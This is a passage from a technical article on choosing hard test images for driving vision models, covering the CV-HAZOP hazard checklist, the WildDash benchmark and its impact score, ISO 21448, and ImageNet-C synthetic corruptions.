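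Next, they combined every parameter with 17 guide words, which are short prompts for imagining a deviation. Seven are standard in any HAZOP: "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". The other ten, such as "close / remote" and "faster / slower", concern space and time. The table shows four of the resulting entries, slightly simplified.

| Part and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Hazard |
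|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | The source is brighter than expected | Lit objects are overexposed |
| Object, reflectance | As well as | The object has both shiny and dull surfaces | Glare distorts recognition of the object |
| Optics, aperture | Where else | Reflections between lenses project the aperture's outline into the image | The algorithm mistakes the outline for an object |
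| Electronics, exposure | Less | The exposure is shorter than expected | Underexposure hides details |

The 52 parameters and 17 guide words give 884 combinations. At least three of the researchers worked on each part of the model and then compared their results. Some combinations made no sense and others had several meanings, so the final list has 947 entries. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger write in the magazine *ERCIM News* that the work took nine computer vision experts a year.

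### Checking Middlebury and KITTI

To show how a tester could use the list, Zendel and colleagues applied it to stereo vision, which estimates distance by matching points between images from two cameras. Six experts went through the 947 entries and judged 552 irrelevant to the task and another 106 impossible to check from the images alone, which left 289. They then looked for at least one example of each in three popular test sets.

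| Test set | Content | Image pairs | Hazards found, out of 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | Indoor scenes | 26 | 34 (12%) |
| Middlebury 2014 | Indoor scenes | 23 | 57 (20%) |
| KITTI | Street scenes | 194 | 76 (26%) |

Even KITTI contained only about a quarter of the relevant hazards, though it did include motion blur and reflections on the windscreen. All three sets lacked many effects of the medium, the sensor and several light sources acting together.

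Zendel and colleagues also tested whether the hazards made matching harder. They outlined the affected area in each image and ran six stereo algorithms, counting a pixel as wrong if the algorithm misplaced its match by more than two pixels. In all 18 combinations of algorithm and test set, the error rate inside the outlined areas was between 1.05 and 2.23 times the rate over the whole images.

As a control, they moved boxes of the same size to random positions. The error rates in those boxes were similar to those for whole images, so the small size of the areas didn't explain the difference. However, they didn't test areas that experts picked as difficult without the checklist. The experiment is therefore better evidence that experts can spot difficult areas than that the checklist helps them do so.

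The KITTI results are also less reliable, because a hazard can spoil the reference data as well as the image. KITTI's reference distances come from a laser scanner, which has trouble with reflective, transparent and very dark surfaces. It supplied distances for 46% of the pixels overall but only 37% of those in the outlined areas, so some of the hardest pixels are not scored. A tester who selects images of wet roads or dirty glass should check that the hazard has not also spoiled the reference data.

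### Were the hazard images the difficult ones?

Analysts can interpret a generic entry in different ways. For *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (2017), Zendel, Honauer and colleagues therefore rewrote the entries for stereo vision as precise descriptions of what a test image must show. Starting from about 750 generic entries, they removed irrelevant ones and merged duplicates until 117 remained. One of the 117 is "Image has parts with clearly visible motion blur".

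At least two people searched each of five groups of test sets for the 117 hazards. The groups were Middlebury, KITTI, Freiburg, HCI Training and Sintel, which comes from an animated film, and together they contained 48 of the hazards. The researchers then ran eight stereo algorithms, only one of them a neural network, and sorted the images by the share of pixels each algorithm got badly wrong.

The hazard images were harder. In every group and for every algorithm, they were overrepresented among images with more than 20% wrong pixels and underrepresented among those with less than 10%. This correlation across whole images doesn't show how much any single hazard contributed, because an image can be hard for several reasons at once.

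Zendel and colleagues also examined how few images are enough to compare algorithms. They used only 13 image pairs with hazards from Sintel, which has 1,064 pairs with true distances. These 13 distinguished the algorithms about as well as 13 random pairs, but had the advantage that each comes with a named reason why an algorithm might fail on it.

A set of 13 images would be far too small to test most classifiers, which give only one right or wrong answer per image. At 50% accuracy, the standard error over 13 answers is 14 percentage points. Each stereo image, by contrast, supplies hundreds of thousands of pixels to score.

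The list of missing cases is at least as useful to someone building a new test set. None of the five groups had a usable example of dried mud on a lens that defocuses part of the image, different patterns of dirt on the two lenses, one camera out of focus, or the radial motion blur of an expanding object. An algorithm could therefore do well on all of these test sets without being tested on images from a dirty lens. Zendel and several of the same researchers later built WildDash, a driving benchmark organised around visual hazards.

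### Turning a list into a set of images

Zendel and colleagues give practical rules for choosing an image for each hazard on their list. The affected area should be large enough to matter, for example 1/64 of the image, and have valid ground truth. An image with a single hazard is better than one with several because a failure is easier to explain. If no such image exists, they choose the one that shows the hazard most strongly.

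Some of these rules need adjusting for object detection. In a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel image, 1/64 of the area is a square of 180 by 180 pixels. A distant pedestrian 10 pixels wide would never qualify, although a smear over her could matter more than a large one over the sky. For a detector, it makes more sense to require that the hazard affect an object the vehicle must respond to.

Taking the strongest example of each hazard is also questionable if the set is meant to measure accuracy, because it shows the model's worst performance rather than its performance across the usual range. Zendel and colleagues recommend several images per hazard, with gradually increasing difficulty, to find where an algorithm starts to fail. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) adds that if a model fails at isolated points in a range, testers may need more data around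 those points to find exactly what conditions cause the failure.

It also helps to decide beforehand what a good output would be. Zendel and colleagues distinguish border cases, in which the algorithm should still produce a meaningful result, from negative cases, in which they expect it to fail in a well-defined way, such as by marking an area as invalid. A faint smear over a pedestrian is a border case, so a detector should still find her. Mud that hides her completely creates a negative case, and a correct system would report that this part of the road is hidden.

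Real images often contain several hazards at once, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, list 22 factors that can degrade a car's camera, including contaminants, scratches, low light and windscreen distortion. They give each factor two or three states, such as normal, low and high, and remove combinations that can't occur.

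Each remaining combination describes conditions under which the model must still meet a stated requirement, such as detecting pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. The factors form five groups with 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 combinations, or 252 in total. But if factors from all five groups can occur together, there are about 81 million combinations. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the choice of which to test first for later work.

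A test set can cover every pair of states instead of every full combination. Ten factors with two states each have 1,024 combinations, but as few as six well-chosen test conditions include every pair. These tests may miss a failure that requires three particular states at once.

### Objections to hard test sets

A hard test set doesn't represent ordinary driving, so its average score can mislead. Suppose the invented classifier gets 950 out of 1,000 ordinary images right and 50 out of 100 smudged ones. Pooling them gives 1,000 out of 1,100, or 90.9%, a figure that describes neither normal driving nor smudges. The remedy is to report 95% and 50% separately and, if an overall figure is needed, to weight each result by how often the condition occurs:

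$$A = \sum_i w_i \, a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the accuracy in condition $i$ and $w_i$ is its share of real images. With weights of 0.995 and 0.005, the result is again 94.775%. This works only if the smudged images are typical of real smudges. If the tester picked the worst ones, the 50% is too low and no weighting between conditions will correct it.

For the same reason, testing on the right 100 km instead of a million, as promised in *ERCIM News*, can't show how often a car will run into the weaknesses it reveals. Zendel and colleagues are right, though, that a short, well-chosen route can reveal weaknesses that a long, dull one misses.

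Those frequencies are often unknown. If smudges affect between 0.1% and 2% of images, they lower the classifier's overall accuracy by between 0.045 and 0.9 points. Overall accuracy is therefore uncertain, but the classifier still gets half the smudged images wrong. Estimating a frequency takes much less work than measuring accuracy, because someone only has to mark whether each image has a smudge. With 20,000 random images and a true share of 0.5%, the standard error of the estimated share is about 0.05 percentage points.

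Such a sample must cover the vehicles, seasons and regions in which the system will operate. ISO 34502 (2022), ISO's standard for scenario-based testing of automated driving, has an annex on whether traffic data is sufficient.

Another objection is that difficulty depends on the model. The stereo results partly support this, since the same outlined areas in KITTI raised one algorithm's error rate by 5% and more than doubled another's. This is a strong argument against choosing images by one model's errors, but a weaker one against choosing them by cause, because a smudge removes contrast whichever network receives the image. If newer models handle a hazard well, the tester can keep some images of that hazard to check that later models don't get worse at it, and collect harder ones.

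Choosing only the images on which most models perform poorly doesn't solve the problem either. Zendel and colleagues warn that this can introduce a large bias towards the chosen error measure and repeat the dataset's existing redundancy. For example, if half of the most difficult images come from one foggy street, half of the hard set will test only that street.

A checklist also can't contain a hazard that nobody has thought of. The list that Shahbeigi and colleagues build on leaves out surface reflections that create ghost images, while *CV-HAZOP* has entries for reflections that an algorithm mistakes for real objects. Either list alone would look more complete than it is. A claim to have covered "90% of all hazards" would also be misleading, because the percentage refers only to the hazards on the list.

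Zendel and colleagues planned to extend their list with lessons from tests and from systems in use. A tester should also keep a random sample alongside the hard one, because random images can contain hazards that nobody anticipated. A random sample can still miss rare hazards, however. A set of 1,000 random images has a 63% chance of including a hazard that affects one image in 1,000, but only a 10% chance of including one that affects one in 10,000.

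Finally, developers may tune a model to a public hard set until it handles those particular smudges, which raises its score without improving its performance on new ones. The AMLAS guidance therefore recommends withholding verification data from the development team. KITTI withholds the true values for part of its data for a similar reason.

A tester can keep the test images secret but publish descriptions of the hazards, such as "dried mud that covers part of a pedestrian", and photograph new examples for each round of tests. If a model scores 85% on the published examples and 60% on equally severe new ones, it has probably learned those particular examples rather than how to handle the hazard.

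### What ISO 21448 asks of test data

Hard samples also matter to carmakers because of ISO 21448, which covers cases such as a smudge that hides a pedestrian from a working camera. ISO defines a "triggering condition" as a specific condition in a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. If a car fails to brake because of the smudge, the smudge is the triggering condition, and the model's inability to cope with it is a performance insufficiency.

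The standard has separate clauses on identifying possible insufficiencies and triggering conditions, evaluating known scenarios, and evaluating unknown ones. Its examples of suitable measures include using test cases that cover the relevant scenarios well and deliberately injecting triggering conditions. It also mentions that the windscreen's optical properties can matter for a camera. BSI, the British standards body, describes identifying appropriate test cases for known insufficiencies and their triggering conditions as a requirement.

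*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) explains that engineers construct these cases by first defining the conditions in which the system is supposed to operate and then looking for triggers within them. This is close to choosing hard samples by cause. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the automotive standards association ASAM, summarises the full goal as safe behaviour in known scenarios and a sufficiently low likelihood of meeting unknown, unsafe ones. A checklist helps with the known scenarios, but the unknown ones require random samples and long test drives.

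Sahu and Carlan say that ISO 21448 requires training and test data to be good approximations of the real world but doesn't explain how to collect such data. Shahbeigi and colleagues make a similar complaint about the range of degraded conditions. According to Simkin's *AI and Functional Safety* (2023), Annex D.2 of the standard covers the implications for machine learning. But that annex is informative, meaning it offers advice and sets no requirements.

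How much testing is enough also depends on the developer's choices. ISO's example of a validation target is "Y" hours without hazardous behaviour, where Y depends on the market and the use. Once someone has decided what risk is acceptable, the rule of three can be used to calculate Y. For example, to be 95% confident that hazardous behaviour occurs less than once in 10,000 hours, a tester needs about 30,000 representative hours without any.

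The later ISO/PAS 8800 deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) works through an example with an object detector. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) still find that existing standards give only high-level guidance. They propose turning each desired property of a dataset into a measurable requirement. For a smudged windscreen, this might be 100 images at each of three severities, with no two from the same drive and a pedestrian or vehicle behind every smudge.

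## What did a benchmark built around visual hazards find?

WildDash is a set of road images chosen for their visual hazards, with the CV-HAZOP checklist as a starting point. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (*WildDash*, 2018) recorded the hazards in each image so that they could score a model separately on, say, the blurred ones. The networks they tested did badly on the set as a whole, and the one they examined by hazard scored lowest on heavily overexposed and very dark images. It is less clear how much of the poor performance the hazards themselves caused.

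### Dashcam images with hazard labels

The images are frames from YouTube dashcam videos that their owners had published under an open licence or agreed to share. Each video had to come from a forward-facing camera and show at least one hazard, with some footage from before and after it. The researchers picked about 1,800 frames from a mix of countries, road types and seasons, then chose the final images from these. Because dashcams usually sit behind the windscreen, the set contains real smudges, raindrops and reflections.

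The models had to label single images, so the researchers dropped most hazards that involve time. They merged the rest into ten groups, partly because they couldn't find enough images of every hazard and because different causes can look the same in a picture. The blur group covers motion blur, defocus and compression artefacts. Overexposure includes glare, underexposure includes twilight and night, and the windscreen group covers smudges, raindrops and reflections of the car's interior. The other six are particles in the air (such as fog or snow), unusual road surfaces, lens distortion, a visible bonnet, partly hidden objects, and unusual examples of a class.

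Each image has a severity of none, low or high for every group. Severity is high if the hazard clearly affects large parts of the image or changes the appearance of people or vehicles. A raindrop therefore counts as high over a pedestrian but low over the sky. The ratings are judgements by eye rather than measurements of smear length or exposure.

The researchers published 70 images with their true labels. They kept the true labels of another 141 images and 15 negative cases secret for the benchmark. In the talk *Testing Robustness of Computer Vision Systems*, team member Murschitz (2018) put the size of the groups at more than 15 images per hazard and severity.

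### Images on which a model may decline to answer

The 15 negative cases lie outside a driving model's task. Five are altered road scenes, such as an upside-down street and a picture with inverted colours. Another five contain little but noise or a blank surface. The last five have nothing to do with real driving and include an aquarium and a close-up of an anthill.

A model can mark any pixel as "void", meaning it gives no label. On a negative image, void is always correct, but so is a sensible label where one exists. In the upside-down street, for example, either void or "road" is correct for a road pixel at the top of the picture.

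On ordinary images, void counts as an error wherever the annotators gave a label, so a model gains nothing on them by marking every pixel as void. According to WildDash's FAQ, the current version weights negative images at 18.6% and the others at 81.4%. With those weights, such a model would score 18.6 overall, while one that scored 30 on ordinary images and 10 on negative ones would score 26.3.

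This rule has a drawback when the glass is dirty. If annotators labelled the road behind a raindrop, a model that marks the area as void loses points, while one that guesses may gain some. None of the 15 negative cases shows a road partly hidden by mud. The set therefore rewards a model for rejecting an image of an aquarium, but hardly tests whether it marks only the blocked part of a street as void.

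The networks tended to have much lower confidence on the altered and unrelated images than on ordinary ones. A developer could therefore turn every label below a confidence threshold into void. The FAQ suggests this for models without a void class, provided the developer applies the threshold to all images and not only to the negative ones.

### A fall from 63.8 to 15.4

Zendel and colleagues trained a dilated residual network separately on three sets of images: Cityscapes, a similar number of images from Mapillary Vistas (a collection of street photographs from around the world), and Mapillary's full training set of 18,000. The table gives mIoU on four test sets.

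| Training images | Cityscapes | Mapillary | WildDash (hidden) | Negative cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 63.8 | 30.3 | 15.4 | 7.2 |
| Mapillary, similar number | 44.8 | 50.2 | 27.4 | 12.9 |
| Mapillary, full set | 46.3 | 52.3 | 29.8 | 27.4 |

The Cityscapes network scored 48 points lower on WildDash than on its own test set. Zendel and colleagues conclude that it can't cope with visual hazards, but the table suggests other causes too. The same network lost 33 points on Mapillary, which *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues, 2022) describes as predominantly clear weather and daytime. Unfamiliar countries and cameras probably account for much of that loss. Cityscapes was recorded in Central European cities and contains few auto rickshaws or images from cheap wide-angle dashcams.

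The second row supports this explanation. Replacing Cityscapes with a similar number of Mapillary images raised the score on WildDash from 15.4 to 27.4, even though most Mapillary images show good weather. Training on six times as many Mapillary images added only 2.4 points more, so the variety of the training images seems to have mattered more than their number.

No single hazard explains why the network trained on all of Mapillary scored 22 points lower on WildDash than on Mapillary. It scored 32.2 on the WildDash images without overexposure, only 2.4 points above its score on the whole set.

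### The impact score

To measure how much each hazard matters, Zendel and colleagues averaged the network's scores separately over the images with none, low and high severity. If these averages are $s_n$, $s_l$ and $s_h$, the impact is

$$\text{impact} = 1 - \frac{\min(s_l, s_h)}{\max(s_n, s_l)}$$

For overexposure, the three averages were 32.2, 23.5 and 17.0, so the impact is 1 − 17.0/32.2 = 0.47. Images with strong overexposure scored 47% lower on average than those with none.

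The 2018 paper prints a different formula, in which "none" and "high" have changed places:

$$1 - \frac{\min(s_l, s_n)}{\max(s_l, s_h)}$$

With the same numbers, this formula gives 1 − 23.5/23.5 = 0, but the paper's table lists 0.47. The formula is evidently a misprint, and *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (Zendel, 2023), a dissertation that reprints the paper, repeats it. The WildDash website gives the working version with the sign reversed, so 0.47 would appear there as −47%.

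The next table shows the results for the network trained on all of Mapillary.

| Hazard | None | Low | High | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 32.2 | 23.5 | 17.0 | 0.47 |
| Underexposure | 31.5 | 31.0 | 20.8 | 0.34 |
| Visible bonnet | 32.9 | 27.8 | 22.4 | 0.32 |
| Blur | 29.0 | 32.2 | 26.6 | 0.17 |
| Lens distortion | 31.4 | 28.2 | 26.8 | 0.15 |
| Windscreen | 31.8 | 28.5 | 27.8 | 0.12 |
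| Unusual examples | 29.0 | 30.7 | 27.9 | 0.09 |
| Road surface | 31.0 | 28.6 | 32.8 | 0.08 |
| Hidden objects | 26.4 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 0.05 |
| Particles in the air | 30.2 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 0.03 |

The score hardly dropped with mild underexposure but was almost 9 points lower with mild overexposure. But the severity labels don't put the two on a common scale, so this doesn't show that overexposure is worse than underexposure by the same number of stops.

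The bonnet's impact is nearly twice that of blur. Whether the bonnet appears in the picture depends mainly on where the camera sits, so this is further evidence that the network relied on a familiar camera position.

The figure for blur is harder to interpret because slightly blurred images scored higher than sharp ones. The formula therefore compares heavy blur with slight blur and gives an impact of 17%, while the loss compared with sharp images is only 8%. For the road surface, the images with the most severe hazard scored highest, but the formula still gives an impact of 8%.

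The formula can't show that hazard images were easier, because the average for low severity appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the numerator can't be larger than the denominator. Chance differences between the groups therefore always push the impact up. For example, if a hazard does no harm, every group has a true average of 30, and the scores of single images typically vary by 8 points, then an average over 16 images varies by about 2. The larger of two such averages is 31.1 on average and the smaller is 28.9, which gives an impact of about 7%. Impacts of 3% to 9% in the table are therefore weak evidence of harm, but chance differences of this size can't explain the 47% for overexposure.

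### Why an impact is only an association

Images with a hazard also differ from the others in the scenes they show. The Mapillary network scored 19.6 in tunnels, compared with 31.3 in cities. Zendel and colleagues attribute this to low light, large uniform surfaces and the rarity of tunnels in the training images. If many of the underexposed images come from tunnels, the impact of underexposure includes the effect of those surfaces. The impact of blur may likewise include the effect of the scene. The network did best at roundabouts (36.6) and poorly on highways (24.5), and Zendel and colleagues suggest that lower speeds at roundabouts may have reduced motion blur, but highways also differ from roundabouts in their layout and traffic.

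Hazards also occur together. Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues point out that in many still images of rain, either no falling drops are visible or the rain covers the windscreen. Images with rain on the windscreen tend to end up in the windscreen group, so that group also includes wet roads and dim skies.

Suppose, for example, that darkness lowers a model's score by 6 points and a wet windscreen lowers it by 4. If 80% of the images with a wet windscreen show night scenes but only 10% of the others do, the gap in scores between the two groups is 4 + (0.8 − 0.1) × 6 = 8.2 points. A tester who attributed the whole gap to the windscreen would overestimate its effect by a factor of about two.

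In general, let $c$ be the score that an image would have had without the hazard. Then the gap between the groups' average scores is

$$\text{gap} = \text{effect of the hazard} + (\bar{c}_{\text{hazard}} - \bar{c}_{\text{other}})$$

where the bars denote averages. In a paired test, the clean and degraded images show the same scene, so the term in brackets is zero. Collecting more images for two separate groups makes the gap more precise but doesn't remove that term. Comparing night images only with other night images would help, but groups of 16 images soon become too small to divide.

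WildDash's images have real dirt, glare and darkness, whereas the degraded images in a paired test usually come from software. A tester could come close to combining real degradation with an identical scene by comparing video frames from just before and just after a wiper clears the glass, since the scene barely changes in that time. WildDash's videos had to include footage from before and after each hazard.

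### What WildDash 2 changed

The second version of WildDash went online in beta in June 2020, according to its changelog, and Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues described it in their 2022 paper. The dataset has 5,032 images from more than 150 countries. Of these, 4,256 are public and 776, including 144 negative cases, form the hidden benchmark.

The groups with severe hazards are still fairly small. Of all images, 4.1% have a high-severity windscreen hazard, compared with 6.0% for blur, 6.7% for underexposure and 8.2% for overexposure. If the shares are the same among the 632 hidden road images, about 26 of them have a severe windscreen hazard and 38 have severe blur.

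The researchers trained networks to recognise hazards so that they could find such images faster. These networks cut the work of searching through video about tenfold for six of the hazards, including exposure errors and windscreen problems but not blur. The network recognised 21 of the 63 images that people had labelled as severely blurred. It worked on frames reduced to 768 pixels wide, which probably removed much of the difference between sharp and blurred images.

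WildDash 2 also tests panoptic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel and also separates individual people and vehicles. The score is panoptic quality, or PQ:

$$PQ = \frac{\sum_{TP} IoU}{|TP|} \times \frac{|TP|}{|TP| + \tfrac{1}{2}|FP| + \tfrac{1}{2}|FN|}$$

$TP$ are the predicted regions that match a real one, $FP$ are the predicted regions that match nothing, and $FN$ are the real regions that the model missed. A match requires an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5, so the score is sensitive to small losses of overlap near that threshold.

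Suppose a scene has four cars, and a model finds three of them with an IoU of 0.8 each but also outlines a car that isn't there. Its PQ for cars is 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.60. If a smudge then lowers the IoU of one car to 0.45, that car counts as both a miss and a false prediction, and PQ drops to 0.8 × 2/4 = 0.40. PQ falls by a third, although the average IoU for the three real cars the model outlined falls by only 15%.

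### The windscreen on the leaderboard

The first three rows of the table below are the three models on the WildDash 2 leaderboard for panoptic segmentation, all of which are old. WildDash's pages for the first two, *seamseg_rvcsubset* and *Baseline Panoptic submission Mapillary Vistas*, describe them as baselines that Zendel trained with a method from 2019. *Robust Vision Challenge 2020* (2020) presented the third. The last two rows come from the 2022 paper.

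| Model | PQ | Blur | Overexposure | Underexposure | Windscreen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seamseg_rvcsubset | 32.4 | −21% | −15% | −24% | −39% |
| seamseg_mvd_ps | 32.1 | −19% | −11% | −28% | −39% |
| EffPS_b1bs4_RVC | 28.2 | −9% | −7% | −20% | −33% |
| Trained on Mapillary | 37.6 | −22.6% | −15.7% | −28.4% | −28.7% |
| The same, then also on WildDash 2 | 42.2 | −15.5% | −6.7% | −11.0% | −26.3% |

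The windscreen has the largest impact of these four hazards in every row. In 2018, its impact was only 12%, compared with 47% for overexposure. The images, the networks and the score all changed in between, so the reversal doesn't mean windscreens became more of a problem or overexposure less of one.

Similar models can show different impacts. The second and fourth rows use the same method and source of training images, but the windscreen impact is 39% in one and 29% in the other. For unusual road surfaces, which the table leaves out, the impacts are 18% and 47%. The amount of training differed, and the website and the paper list slightly different classes for the evaluation.

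Each impact is relative to the model's own score, so the low impacts of the third model, EffPS_b1bs4_RVC, don't mean it is the best choice for a dirty windscreen. For example, a model whose score falls from 40 to 30 has an impact of 25%, and one whose score falls from 28 to 24 has an impact of 14%, but the first still scores higher on the degraded images.

The last two rows show the effect of training on hazard images. Zendel and colleagues first trained the network on Mapillary until its score there stopped improving, then continued with equal numbers of Mapillary and public WildDash 2 images. PQ rose by 4.6 points on the hidden images and fell by one point on Mapillary. The impacts of underexposure and overexposure fell by more than half, but the impact of the windscreen hardly changed.

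One possible reason is that raindrops and reflections hide parts of the scene, which training can't restore. Severe windscreen images were also the rarest of these four kinds in the dataset, and they vary widely, from wipers to reflected dashboards. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

The researchers used the Mann–Whitney U test to check whether the differences between severity groups could be due to chance. The test compares how the images in two groups rank by score and doesn't assume that the scores follow a bell curve. For the network trained only on Mapillary, the p-values for blur, both exposure errors and the windscreen were 0.006 or lower, so differences that large would be rare if the groups scored alike. Zendel and colleagues say that impacts with p-values below 5% can be trusted, but the test can't separate the effect of a dirty windscreen from that of the rainy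 night that came with it.

After the network was trained on WildDash 2, the p-values for blur and overexposure rose to about 0.06. Zendel and colleagues take this as a sign that the network generalises better. The smaller impacts support that interpretation, but a p-value just above 0.05 doesn't show that a hazard has become harmless, and the impact of blur was still 15.5%.

More recent results on WildDash fit the evidence that varied training images help. *Knowledge Distillation for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports that training on several diverse datasets produced large and consistent gains on WildDash but none on Mapillary. The overall gains don't show whether the models got better at handling smudges or at recognising unfamiliar streets.

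Much research on how well segmentation models perform in new conditions uses other test sets. The survey *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) compares methods on Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary, and *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization* (2026) calls a test on these three a common benchmark. It summarises each model by its average mIoU over the three datasets, so a model could raise its average and still fail when the windscreen is wet.

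## Do synthetic corruptions predict failures on real images?

Most paired tests use synthetic corruptions because software can make a degraded copy of any image with almost no effort. The important question for safety is whether a model that fails on synthetic blur or darkness also fails on real blur or darkness.

The evidence suggests that synthetic corruptions often predict failures on real images if the real degradation is mild. In a 2026 experiment, Wei and colleagues used synthetic corruptions to pick the riskiest fifth of a set of images for each classifier. On average, that fifth contained 67% of the images the classifier misclassified in mildly degraded photographs of a screen, and 45% of those it misclassified in photographs of prints. Under the harshest camera settings, this method was hardly better than picking images at random.

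### How ImageNet-C works

The best-known set of synthetic corruptions is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. They wanted a fixed standard, so that researchers could not change the test as they went along or report only the distortions on which their own method did well. The set has 15 main corruptions in four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (from the random arrival of light) and impulse noise (scattered pixels with wrong values).
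- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion blur and zoom blur.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 corruptions at five severities each to ImageNet's validation images, producing 75 versions of each image. Where they could, they also added random variation within a severity, so each image has its own fog pattern, for example.

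Some corruptions are much harder than others, so they divided a model's errors by those of AlexNet, as they did for the flip rate. If $E_{s,c}$ is the model's error rate under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet misclassifies 78.6% of images with motion blur, and ResNet-50 misclassifies about 61.3%. ResNet-50's corruption error for motion blur is its error rate divided by AlexNet's, 61.3/78.6, or 78%. The average of these corruption errors over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE.

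A model can get a low corruption error just by being more accurate on every image, including clean ones. To measure how much a corruption adds to the errors, Hendrycks and Dietterich also subtract each network's clean error rate:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}$$

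ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9% of clean images and AlexNet 43.5%. Motion blur adds 37.4 points to ResNet-50's error rate and 35.1 points to AlexNet's, a relative corruption error of 107%. By this measure, ResNet-50 is slightly more sensitive to motion blur than AlexNet, although it still classifies more of the blurred images correctly.

The next table shows six of the corruptions. The third column follows from the published corruption errors. All figures are percentages.

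| Corruption | AlexNet's error | ResNet-50's error | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 56.5 | 32 | 57 | 62 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 47 | 77 | 132 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 61 | 78 | 107 |
| Defocus | 82.0 | 61 | 75 | 97 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 62 | 75 | 97 |
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 71 | 80 | 104 |

Dividing by AlexNet's errors can hide large differences in a model's error rates across corruptions. ResNet-50's corruption errors for JPEG compression and motion blur are almost the same, 77% and 78%, but it misclassifies 47% of the compressed images and 61% of the blurred ones. Plain error rates are more useful to someone who needs to know how often a model fails.

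### From AlexNet to current classifiers

In the 2019 results, ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the progress from AlexNet to ResNet on corrupted images came mostly from better accuracy in general. Some other designs lost less accuracy under corruption, including ResNeXt-101, a larger variant of ResNet, which had an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%.

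A network with lower accuracy on clean images could also be more robust to corruptions. DenseNet-121 made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%) but had a lower mean corruption error (mCE), at 73.4%.

Object detectors of that period had similar trouble. In *Benchmarking robustness in object detection* (2019), standard detectors fell to between 30% and 60% of their original performance on corrupted versions of three datasets, including Cityscapes.

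The experiment by Wei and colleagues gives some idea of how newer classifiers handle corrupted images. They tested 44 models, from AlexNet to a 6.7-billion-parameter version of DINOv3, most of them CLIP-type networks. When the models had classified a clean image correctly, they misclassified its corrupted copies 6.5% of the time at severity 2 and 13.7% at severity 4, averaged over nine types of corruption.

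These figures look better than ImageNet-C scores would, because the models chose among 200 classes instead of 1,000, six of the 15 corruptions were missing, and images that a model got wrong when clean didn't count. They still suggest that many current classifiers cope with moderate synthetic corruption, and that this part of the test therefore no longer separates good models from very good ones.

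### What a severity level means

The five severity levels in ImageNet-C are program settings, and nobody has matched them to physical quantities such as exposure time or the thickness of a layer of dirt. Severity 3 for fog is not equivalent to severity 3 for motion blur, and two programs that both offer "Gaussian blur" at severity 3 may apply different amounts of it.

Reusing ImageNet-C's blur settings on larger images also makes the test much easier. ImageNet-C images are normally 224 pixels wide, so a 10-pixel smear covers 4.5% of the width, compared with 0.5% in a driving image 1,920 pixels wide. Severity would be easier to compare if testers reported the smear as a share of the object's width and the exposure error in stops.

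The source images also limit how well these tests predict real failures. ImageNet's photographs are mostly ones that people chose to keep. Darkening a noon street scene produces a dark street with headlamps off and sharp shadows, unlike a photograph taken at night. A model may pass on the darkened image because the shapes are easy to recognise, but fail at night for reasons that have little to do with exposure.

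ImageNet-C also applies only one main corruption to each image, whereas a real camera at dusk often produces blur and noise together. Every ImageNet-C image also undergoes light JPEG compression when it is saved.

### Blur and haze that depend on distance

ImageNet-C treats near and far objects alike because ImageNet's photographs come without distances. This matters most for haze. Haze replaces part of the light from an object with a pale glow, and the share $t$ of the object's own light that reaches the camera falls with distance $Z$:

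$$I = t\,J + (1 - t)\,A, \qquad t = e^{-\beta Z}$$

Here $J$ is the brightness of the object in clear air, $A$ is the brightness of the haze and $\beta$ is its density. Suppose a pedestrian has brightness 40, the road behind her has brightness 80, and $\beta$ is 0.02 per metre. At 20 m, 67% of the light gets through, and the contrast between her and the road falls from 40 to 27. At 100 m, only 14% gets through, and the contrast falls to about 5. A filter that lets 40% of the light through everywhere leaves a contrast of 16 at both distances, so the near pedestrian is harder to see than she would be in haze, and the far one is much easier to see.

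Depth can matter less for defocus. If the focus distance of the driving camera in the first section shifts to 1 m, a point 10 m away spreads over 5.6 pixels and a point 100 m away over 6.2, so a uniform blur would be nearly correct for everything on the road.

In *Putting Image Manipulations in Context*, Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2018) tested person detectors on images with simulated haze and defocus that varied with distance, using depth from stereo cameras. They also tested ordinary filters that need no depth. With both kinds of change, performance collapsed in some cases where a person would barely notice a difference in the image.

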